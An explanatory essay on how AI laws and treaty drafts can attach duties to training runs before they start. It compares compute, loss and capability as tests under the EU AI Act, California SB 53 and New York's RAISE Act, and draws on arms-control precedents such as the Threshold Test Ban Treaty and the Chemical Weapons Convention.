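# Declaring AI training runs in advance, and the problem of tests known only afterwards

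## What a developer knows before, during and after a training run

Developers build large AI models in training runs, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Legislators, treaty drafters and AI companies have begun to attach duties to these runs. Some rules require the developer to tell an authority about a large run, some would make the developer wait for permission, and some proposals would forbid runs past a certain limit. Drafters often want the duty to apply before training begins, because a thief can copy a finished model and its developer can start using it the day training ends.

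A duty to give notice before a training run cannot depend on a fact that exists only when the run ends. When the run starts, the developer knows how many chips it has and what it plans to do with them, but not how well the model will predict text or what the model will be able to do. An honest developer may therefore be unable to follow a rule such as "give notice before you train a model that can write dangerous malware".

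An *ex ante test* is a legal test whose answer the developer can work out before the run starts. An *after-the-fact trigger* is a condition that puts a duty into effect but that nobody can observe until the run is under way or over.

### The stages of a run

A model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, start with random values. Software feeds the model text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. One round of this is a step. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats the step hundreds of thousands of times over web pages, code and scientific papers. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents one such run in unusual detail. The team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial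 Intelligence, trained its largest model for 450,000 steps on 15.1 trillion tokens.

Midtraining continues the same exercise on a smaller body of better-chosen text, about 1.9 trillion tokens in K2's case, and trains the model to handle long documents. Post-training uses different exercises. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

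*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model at the Allen Institute for AI took about 47 days up to the end of midtraining and its long-document stage, then about 9 days for post-training. Post-training was messier than the earlier stages because the team ran each part of it several times with different settings. It also had no natural end, since the team later ran reinforcement learning for longer and got a better model.

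### Before the start: chips, time, model, data, method

A hypothetical run shows what the developer can calculate in advance. It uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Chips never reach their peak speed in a real job. At 40% utilization, the cluster delivers 4×10^18 FLOP per second, or about 3.5×10^23 FLOP a day. The developer plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 6.7 trillion tokens of text.

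Training compute, the total FLOP spent on training the model, follows from those last two figures. The standard estimate, which *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) applies to a range of recent models, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of tokens. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Here C is 6 × (2×10^11) × (6.7×10^12), or about 8×10^24 FLOP, which the cluster gets through in about 23 days. If the developer lets the run continue, the total passes 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, on about day 29.

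The developer can also estimate compute from chips and time, but this is less reliable. If engineers raised utilization from 40% to 50%, the same chips would deliver almost 10^25 FLOP in the same 23 days. The number of chips can also change during a run. Ettinger and colleagues spent 9.5 days of pretraining on 512 chips and the next 35 on 1,024. That change would have made a declaration in chips or days wrong, but not one in parameters and tokens.

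Developers have their own reasons to get these figures right. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a state-of-the-art run can use tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so a company budgets its compute whether or not a regulator asks. The European Commission makes a similar point in its guidelines, saying that planning a large run "includes the upfront allocation of compute resources" (quoted in PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*).

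The developer also chooses the method, and the K2 Team made its main choices early. It set learning rates by a rule fitted on small models and chose its data mix using predicted scores at full scale. There were more surprises in post-training. One reinforcement-learning recipe failed on the smallest model, so the team alternated mathematics and coding instead. Two other small models tended to get stuck in repetitive loops, so the team added a short extra stage to fix this. A declared method is a statement of intent, and the developer will sometimes have good reason to depart from it.

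### During the run: loss and checkpoints

Once training starts, the developer can watch the loss, the model's average error in predicting text. For n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.69 is therefore a perplexity of 2, which means that the model is on average as unsure as if it faced two equally likely tokens. The proper measure uses held-out text, which the model never saw in training, but the figure that engineers watch from step to step is the loss on the training text itself.

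Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model made partway through training. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps. It went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during pretraining, discarding the training done since. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, a little under 1% of the run.

Loss is of little use as a legal test until someone fixes the text and the unit, even though it is a single number available from the first day. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a shared measure across companies in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The K2 Team's training run shows why the text matters. The team switched to a new mix of data after 210,000 steps. Training loss averaged 0.88 just before the switch and 1.10 just after, and it was still 0.98 after another 240,000 steps. The model had by then been through twice as much training, but its loss was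 higher because the text was different. Differences in units also make figures hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them any better.

### After the run: capability

Capability gain, the rise in a model's scores on tests of tasks, arrives last and unevenly. Between the first and fourth stages of midtraining, K2's largest model went from 70.7 to 84.9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Those later stages used about 0.8 trillion tokens, roughly a twentieth of what pretraining had used. At one checkpoint of a smaller K2 model, the score on a test of general knowledge had dropped by about 28 points and the score on a test of school mathematics by about 15, with no matching jump in the loss.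 Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. An inspector who had tested only the earlier checkpoint would have badly underrated the model.

Even after training ends, a developer does not know everything a model can do, because its benchmark scores also depend on the effort put into the prompts, the tools and the surrounding software. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) therefore contains two sets of forecasts for the same benchmarks, one for low effort and one for high effort. A capability figure describes a model together with the prompts, tools and software used on the date of the test.

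### Which quantities a developer can declare

A quantity is *declarable* for a training run if the developer knows enough at the start to tell, within an agreed error, which side of the threshold the run will fall on. If the developer's estimate is q, the agreed error is e and the threshold is T, this means that either q(1 + e) is below T or q(1 − e) is above T.

The size of the error can determine whether a developer knows in advance if a run will cross a threshold. Take the example run, at 8×10^24 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^25. With an error of 10%, the total is at most 8.8×10^24, clearly below the threshold. With an error of 30%, the total could be anywhere from 5.6×10^24 to 1.04×10^25, so the run might cross it. The EU guidelines ask for accuracy within 30%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). At that tolerance, any run planned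 at between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP could end up on either side of the threshold.

A developer can keep a run within its declared compute by stopping when it reaches that figure. Nobody can do this with capability, because by the time a test shows the gain, the model already has it. Loss is an intermediate case, because a developer can stop when the loss falls to a limit but cannot promise at the start that the planned run will stay above it.

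| Candidate test | When the developer knows the answer | What can still change it | Link to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a given training method | Before the start | A decision to add or swap a stage | Strong for a few methods, blind to scale |
| Planned training compute | Before the start, within a stated error | A decision to train for longer | Loose |
| Reduction in loss | During pretraining; earlier only as a forecast | Choice of data, instability in the run | Closer, but covers pretraining only |
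| Capability gain | During and after training, and again with each new tool | Post-training, prompts, software | Closest |

The tests further down the table are closer to what people fear, but harder to answer in advance. Heim and Koessler describe this as a trade-off between ease of measurement and correlation with risk. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms, so that equal amounts should give equal ability. But the adjustment requires measuring the model's performance, so the figure comes too late for an ex ante test.

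The link between pretraining and capability has also weakened since 2024, when Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They gave this advice partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to that compute, and they doubted that post-training could let a model skip generations. Their advice now looks dated on this point. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's published curve as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that when the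 base model's perplexity is held constant, the capability of models with public parameters still rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this also applies to the closed companies.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But general strength is different from a particular dangerous skill. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at the next levels of loss, but says "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted by Davidmanheim).

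### Notification, authorization and prohibition

How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether the law calls for notification, authorization or prohibition. *Notification* means telling an authority about a run. *Authorization* means the run may not start or continue until the authority agrees. *Prohibition* means nobody may carry out the run.

A notification duty can work with a rough test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes one such duty, under which a provider must notify the Commission when it is developing a model with systemic risk. A developer who is unsure whether the duty applies can file anyway and correct the figures later. The rule can also remove the doubt by requiring notice whenever the top of the estimated range crosses the threshold. The developer of the example run, with its 30% error, would then have to give notice.

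Mistakes about authorization are more expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues use, 10,000 chips cost $480,000 a day. A 30-day wait with the chips idle would cost $14.4 million, against about $11 million for the 23 days of training. This is the worst case, since the developer could give the chips other work. The developer needs to know well in advance whether it must apply, and the authority needs something to judge, which before the run starts can only be a plan.

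Prohibition needs the most certainty, because a developer who misjudges whether a run is covered has broken the law. A ban on starting any run planned above a given compute threshold is certain enough. A ban on starting a run that will turn out to produce a given capability is certain enough only if it excuses developers who could not have known, and liability then depends largely on what they should have foreseen.

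Heim and Koessler suggest, as a rule of thumb, that crude proxies for risk should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements, and that burdensome, final ones should wait for better measures. This is sensible, but it addresses only how well a threshold tracks risk, not whether a developer can tell in advance which side of it they will be on. The measures that track risk best are also the worst for telling this in advance. A strict duty that applies before training needs a test that is tolerably good at both.

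Any test will sometimes burden a harmless model and sometimes miss a dangerous one. The first mistake is usually reversible. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them once tests show that the model does not need them. The second mistake is harder to correct, and how hard depends on the test. Suppose the developer of the example run declares 8×10^24 FLOP, gives no notice, and on day 23 decides to carry on. It still has almost six days before the total reaches 10^25, enough time to send a notice or stop. If the threshold were a capability, the developer would first learn of the mistake from testing a model that already had the capability.

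## Planned compute as the test in statutes

Legislators have based their rules on training compute because developers can declare it in advance. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. EU law requires a notice about each model that has crossed the threshold or is going to. The two states use a developer's plans only to decide which companies the law covers.

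### The EU procedure

The AI Act's duties fall on the provider of a model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure, in addition to producing the documentation that the Act requires for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can confirm a model's capabilities only after training it, but can work out beforehand whether the presumption will apply.

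The European Commission's *Article 52* page says the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The duty can therefore arise before the model meets the condition. The legislators gave their reason in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 112*. They reasoned that developers allocate compute upfront, so a provider can know before training is complete whether the model will meet the condition. The recital does not claim that the provider can know this before training starts.

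In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks providers to estimate their cumulative compute before starting the large pretraining run, since they plan and allocate compute before then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute, during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total is going to cross the threshold.

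The Commission's guidelines also require less certainty than the Act. The Act's wording covers a provider that knows its model will meet the condition. Under the guidelines, a provider may have to give notice once it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet it. A company that plans a run just below the threshold, with an option to extend it, might therefore have to give notice under the guidelines but not under the Act's wording. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is right.

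The notice is short. The Commission wants the compute estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the provider made it, including any approximations. The notice does not have to arrive before training starts. A provider that finishes its estimate the day before the run could file on day 13 and still meet the outer deadline, though it would struggle to argue that it acted without delay. By then, a cluster like the one in the example run would have used about 4.5×10^24 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission but does not need its authorization, so it does not have to wait for a reply.

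A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the model does not exist yet, the evidence can include forecast benchmark scores. The provider bears the burden of proof, and making the argument does not suspend its duties. The Commission will not accept safeguards, planned or in place, as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk class. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially.

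A provider that stays silent risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can classify the model without the provider's help. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

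The EU revised the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists its main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that undress people in pictures. None of these alters the compute threshold, and the consolidated text of Article 51 still sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations.

### Counting the operations

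Providers may use any method of estimation, and the European Commission describes two. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second and U the average utilization. The example run's 8×10^24 FLOP is this product for 23 days at 40% utilization. If the number of chips changes partway, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

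The architecture method counts the operations that the model itself requires. For many large language models, it reduces to the earlier formula, C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. The Commission offers this shortcut only for some dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For other designs, the provider calculates the operations in one full pass through the model and multiplies them by the number of passes.

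The two methods can give different results. The Commission assumed 50% utilization for two models whose developers had published only chip-hours. The same assumption would overstate the example run's compute by a quarter. Every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision, so a developer cannot reduce the total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

The choice of which compute to include can matter more than the method of counting it. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, whether in pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts if the data are not public, including compute for samples the developer discarded. Providers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments with synthetic data, and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during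 reinforcement learning.

Synthetic data alone could push the example run over the threshold. Suppose that one trillion of its 6.7 trillion tokens are synthetic, and that the developer generated them with an existing model of the same size and kept one sample in ten. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so generating all 10 trillion tokens would take 2 × (2×10^11) × 10^13, or 4×10^24 FLOP. This would bring the total to 1.2×10^25 FLOP, although the pretraining run is the same.

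### An honest estimate below the line

The provider judges for itself whether its estimate is within the Commission's 30% margin, and the Commission expects it to document its assumptions and uncertainties. As calculated earlier, the example run could reach 1.04×10^25 FLOP within that margin. But under the guidelines, the duty to notify depends on the estimate, not on the top of the range. The provider therefore in good faith files nothing for a run that may end above the threshold.

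The duty to keep monitoring compute is supposed to deal with this, but it catches some errors better than others. The developer will notice if the run goes on longer than planned, but if the developer has misjudged utilization, monitoring may repeat the mistake. At a true utilization of 52% instead of 40%, the example run would reach 1.04×10^25 FLOP in the planned time, and a developer who logged only chip-hours would see nothing unusual. The developer could find the error by counting the tokens processed.

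If the rule used the top of the range instead, a developer with a 30% error would have to give notice from about 7.7×10^24 FLOP, and one with a 10% error only from 9.1×10^24. Developers with more precise estimates could therefore do larger runs without giving notice, a useful incentive that the present guidelines lack.

### Intention in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses a test of intention instead of knowledge. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to exceed the 10^26 threshold, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The New York State Senate's bill text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shows that New York's law now has the same clause. The governor signed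 that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives the two laws the same scope, except that the RAISE Act requires a connection to New York.

Both laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so no model meets the definition on its first day of training. The clause also counts intended compute, which means a company can become a frontier developer as soon as training starts. It is hard to find a better ex ante test, since a developer always knows what it intends. If a developer plans to use 9×10^25 FLOP but miscounts and unintentionally exceeds the threshold, the words "has used" still bring it within the law.

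Intention is harder for outsiders to establish. Suppose a company plans a run of 9×10^25 FLOP and sets aside money for another 3×10^25 if the results look good. The definitions do not settle whether a conditional plan is an intention, and a regulator would have to argue from budgets, chip contracts and internal messages. The EU guidelines handle this case better because their test is how likely the run is to cross the threshold, not what the company has decided to do.

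The label triggers few duties before training. In both states, the developer's main duty for an individual model is to publish a report no later than the model's release. New York also bars a large frontier developer, one with over $500 million in annual revenue, from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contact people. The company must renew it every two years or when those details change, but doesn't have to tell the state when it starts a training run.

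American law came closer to requiring developers to declare individual runs in 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports on ongoing and planned training of the largest models, above the same threshold of 10^26 operations that California later adopted (DLA Piper, 2025). In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports that would have included runs planned for the next six months. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. Those reports would have given the government earlier warning than the EU procedure does, though many of the reported plans would have changed before training began.

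California also considered stricter rules in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that SB 53 leaves out many of that bill's stricter requirements, including ones that applied before training. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 1047 combined the 10^26 threshold with a cost of over $100 million, calculated at the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. Fixing the price at the start meant that developers could declare the cost in advance. If the bill had used actual spending, a rise in chip prices during training could have changed a model's legal status.

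| Rule | Line (FLOP) | When a future crossing counts | What the authority learns about a run before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | When it "becomes known" | Estimated compute and method |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | When the developer intends it | No notice of the run |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | When the developer intends it | No notice of the run, only a filing about the company |
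| 2024 Commerce proposal (not in force) | 10^26 | When planned within six months | Quarterly reports on planned and current runs |

The example run is far too small for the American laws. Its cluster would need about 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### Extending and splitting runs

A developer might try to avoid an EU notice by planning a run just under the threshold and extending it once it is going well. Suppose the developer of the example run decides on day 23 to continue to day 35. The two-week notice period starts with that decision, so the deadline is day 37. The run ends two days before that, at about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so the Commission might not learn of it until it is over. The developer would still be in breach if it had waited without reason, and the stricter duties would still have applied from the moment the total crossed the threshold.

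This is tolerable for a notice, because the Commission loses a few weeks and can still ask its questions. The same design would fail for a permit, since the developer could finish training first and apply afterwards. A permit would also have to require the developer to stop at its declared figure until it has declared a new one. Stopping is easy, because a developer can save a checkpoint and resume from it later.

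Splitting one run into several is a less promising way to stay under a threshold. A developer could train to 6×10^24 FLOP, call that a finished model, and start a second run of 6×10^24 from the saved parameters. But the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as work on the same model, including work that others do on the provider's behalf. It also counts the compute used to produce any parameters that a developer merges or reuses as a starting point. California and New York likewise add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run.

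These replies are good because reused parameters link the second run to the first, but they do not cover a product that passes each question to one of several separately trained models. Three such models trained with 6×10^24 FLOP each would all fall below the threshold, since the Commission adds up compute by model, not by product. How much of a loophole this is depends on how good such a collection can be compared with one large model. A developer would normally choose this design for technical reasons.

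A developer could also split a run between companies. New York's definition of a person includes a group acting in concert, which covers partners who divide the work to stay below the compute threshold. It does not obviously cover an unrelated company that continues training a published model.

### Post-training, synthetic data and distillation

Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, but the EU and both states also count reinforcement learning, so moving work from pretraining into reinforcement learning does not lower the total. Including reinforcement learning makes the forecast less certain, because before pretraining starts the developer has to estimate the compute for a stage that it may not have designed yet and that, as the Olmo team found, has no natural end. The example run is 2×10^24 FLOP below the threshold. Its developer might use that up through a series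 of updates over the following year and exceed the threshold with a minor one, long after the model's release.

A developer could lower the count more easily by publishing its synthetic data. The guidelines let providers leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because nobody may be able to tell such data apart from the rest of the public web. This makes sense for text collected from elsewhere, but the guidelines contain no exception for data that the developer generated and published itself. In the earlier variant of the example run, publishing the synthetic tokens would bring the total back from 1.2×10^25 to 8×10^24 FLOP. The best protection against this is probably that the developer would be giving its competitors a valuable dataset.

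A more serious gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "parent". The Commission lets the provider leave the parent's training compute out of the student's total. A student trained with 3×10^24 FLOP is thus counted at that figure even if its parent took 10^26 FLOP to train, though much of the student's ability may have come from the parent.

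The obvious defense is that the parent is itself subject to the law, which is true if it is on the EU market. If the developer keeps the parent in-house, the Commission still treats it as placed on the market when its use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or when its use affects the rights of people in the EU. One could argue that making a commercial student is essential in this sense. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope, but the Commission's guidelines do not mention a parent used only for teaching.

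An earlier New York State Senate bill counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, regardless of how much compute its own training used. The 2026 amendment dropped this clause. It was hard to apply before training because distillation meant training a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, in the definition quoted in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A developer could not be sure the smaller model had those capabilities until it had tested it. A clause that applied whenever a developer planned to train on a covered model's outputs would avoid this problem. It would also cover many small and harmless models, so it would suit a light duty to notify better than a heavy one.

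### Modifying someone else's model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose models.

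The Commission chose a relative line because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute, so a fixed line would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. This argument is fair about effort but less convincing about danger. For a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, a third is about 1.7×10^26, so another company could use sixteen times the EU's own threshold on reinforcement learning without becoming a provider under this criterion. California's SB 1047 would have applied a fixed line of 3×10^25 FLOP to the fine-tuning of a covered model, less than a fifth of the EU figure in this case.

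The rule also leaves a gap around the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A third of the example run's compute is about 2.7×10^24 FLOP. If another company trained the model with a further 2.5×10^24, the total would be 1.05×10^25. Neither company would have a clear duty to notify, because the second would be below the one-third threshold and the first would have done nothing new. The Commission could still act, since the criterion is only indicative and it can designate a model on its own initiative. The Commission says that few modifications reach a third now and that it wrote the rule with the future in mind. But it would be simple to add a fixed alternative for modifications that take a model over 10^25.

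In California and New York, the test is how much compute "the person has used". A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's enormous model has not itself used 10^26 operations, so it does not seem to become a frontier developer. This spares small companies, but it also misses a capable developer who modifies a powerful public model.

### Too many notices, and unchecked ones

A developer could also defeat a notification rule by declaring every experiment, since the authority would then learn little from any one notice. This is unlikely in the EU, where a provider that files a notice takes on the stricter duties unless it can persuade the Commission that they shouldn't apply, and the model goes on a public list. The danger is greater with a free-standing duty to notify, where filing costs nothing and failing to file brings a fine. Such a rule would need to require a serious estimate of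 planned compute in each notice, and perhaps a fee.

Even when developers act in good faith, notices can become less useful as ordinary training runs grow past a fixed compute threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the state's response, a yearly review by the California Department of Technology with recommendations to the legislature. The EU's compute figure, given to two significant digits, also helps because the Commission can at least tell a run of 1.1×10^25 FLOP from one of 5×10^26 and decide which to look at first.

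All of this assumes that the declared number is true. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The Commission can already demand information and evaluate models. To check a compute estimate, it needs fairly mundane records of chip-hours, token counts, utilization and the compute behind any synthetic data. A developer who lied would have to keep these records consistent with each other and with its cloud bills, which is an advantage of compute over vaguer things that a law might ask a company to declare.

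### More ability for the same compute

Even an honest and exact declaration of planned compute does not account for better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that improved methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a run of 1.25×10^24 FLOP would produce a model as able as one that used to take 10^25. The example run, still below the EU line, would match an older run of 6.4×10^25. The developer would have declared its compute correctly and given no notice, though the model would be well beyond those the legislators had in mind.

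Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Whether the threshold should go up or down is less clear. If its purpose is to cover models above a fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the threshold is also meant to "reflect the state of the art", which is a reason to raise it as the leading models grow. Orrick describes the California review as a response to too many companies coming within the law, which also suggests raising the threshold. If the threshold rises with the largest runs, it will miss more and more smaller runs that produce models as capable as earlier leading ones.

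The European Commission can designate a capable model that is below the compute threshold, but it needs evidence of what the model can do or how widely people use it, so this will usually happen after training. The Commission also excludes from the count any compute spent on research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. It is unclear whether the exclusion still applies if an AI system runs the experiments and rewrites the training code itself. Counting research compute would not help much anyway, because a developer needs to make a discovery only once and can then use it in every later run.

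## How treaties handle limits that are measured only afterwards

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem long before AI laws existed. They wanted to limit things that a state could plan but not know exactly until later, such as the force of a nuclear explosion or a year's output of a chemical. Their treaties tolerate small mistakes, let states amend their declared plans, and require reporting to begin earlier. Two recent drafts of an AI treaty are much stricter. They would ban training above a fixed amount of compute and require permission for runs a hundred times smaller.

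### A tolerance for nuclear tests

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It bans underground weapon tests with a yield, or explosive energy, of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A device's designers can estimate its yield beforehand, but they have to explode it to learn the actual figure. Even then they could not measure it precisely, according to Edward Ifft, deputy head of the US negotiating team, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

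A state could therefore break the treaty by accident. In a separate understanding, which the US government sent to the Senate with the treaty, the two sides agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though they would be a cause for concern and a subject for consultation. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* also attributes this allowance to the technical uncertainty in predicting yields.

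The number of tests this allowance covers depends on how close to the cap a state plans them. Suppose, for illustration, that actual yields follow a bell curve around the planned yield, with a standard deviation of 10%. A state that planned every test at 150 kilotons would exceed the cap about half the time. If it planned them at 129 kilotons, about one in twenty would exceed the cap, so it could expect one breach a year from twenty tests.

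Measurement was the harder problem. Both sides observed the cap from 1976 but did not ratify the treaty until 1990, so they never exchanged the data on past tests and local rock that was supposed to make their estimates reliable. American seismologists had to infer Soviet yields from ground waves thousands of kilometers away. The hard rock at the Soviet site absorbed less of each blast than the softer rock in Nevada, and the American method did not allow for this well enough. American newspaper columnists used leaks to accuse the Soviets of cheating. Scientists could not refute the charge, because the same data supported estimates on either side of 150 kilotons. Years later, the Americans accepted that lower British estimates were more accurate. Ifft does not know whether the Soviets ever exceeded the cap, or how often the United States did so by accident. An allowance for slight breaches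 was of little use while the two sides could not agree on whether any had occurred.

A new verification protocol, in force from 1990, relied much more on plans. Each side had to announce its tests in advance. If the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, the other side could inspect the site. If it was above 50 kilotons, the other side could also measure the yield, using a cable in a hole drilled near the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it rose, and the inspectors calculated the yield from the wave's speed. The cap still applied to the actual yield, known only after the test, but the right to measure depended on the planned yield. Because that right began well below the cap, a test that the other side had no right to measure could break the cap only if its yield was at least three times what was planned.

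The negotiators also planned for evasion. Explosions within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a two-kilometer circle counted as one test, and their yields were added together. A state could not avoid measurement by planning all its tests at 49 kilotons, because the other side could still measure one or two of its largest tests each year. If a state raised a test's planned yield from below 50 kilotons to above it, the other side could reconsider whether to verify the test. If it chose to verify it, the test had to wait at least 180 days.

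Both countries also used nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Nobody could reliably tell from an explosion what it was for, so the negotiators classified explosions by location. Every nuclear explosion at a declared test site counted as a weapons test, and a separate treaty covered explosions elsewhere.

This protocol has had little use. The Soviets monitored two American tests under it before US testing stopped in 1992. The Americans never monitored a Soviet test, because Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in 1991.

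### An amendable plan for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has to cover ordinary factories, because many chemicals that can be made into weapons also have commercial uses. Part VII of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* deals with one such group, the Schedule 2 chemicals. A state must declare any plant site that handled more than a set amount in any of the past three years, or is expected to next year. The amount is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical.

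The state files its plan for the coming year at least 60 days before the year begins. For each chemical, the plan gives how much the site expects to produce, process or consume, when, and for what purpose. If a company later decides on an additional activity, the state must declare it at least five days beforehand. Within 90 days of the end of the year, the state files a second declaration with the actual amounts. Inspectors can then check the site's records against both. They give at least 48 hours' notice and choose sites so that nobody can predict exactly when they will come.

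This approach is more relaxed than the test ban's. A wrong forecast is not in itself a violation, so an honest company has no reason to fear making one, and a second declaration makes it easy to see which companies are often wrong. The plan covers a quantity that the plant controls, much as a developer controls planned compute.

States are more punctual in declaring their plans than in reporting what they did. For 2024, 39 states, or 95% of those with activities to declare, filed at least part of their plans on time, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2024), which administers the convention. Of the 88 states that declared activities or facilities for 2023, 68 (77%) met the deadline (OPCW, 2025). The two groups of states differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an authority should not count on receiving the second declaration promptly.

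### An earlier trigger for nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It needs to know the design of a new facility early enough to plan its inspections. Under a 1976 rule known as Code 3.1, states had to report a new facility "normally no later than 180 days" before it was due to receive nuclear material (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). This left the agency too little time, so it changed the rule in the early 1990s. States must now report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it.

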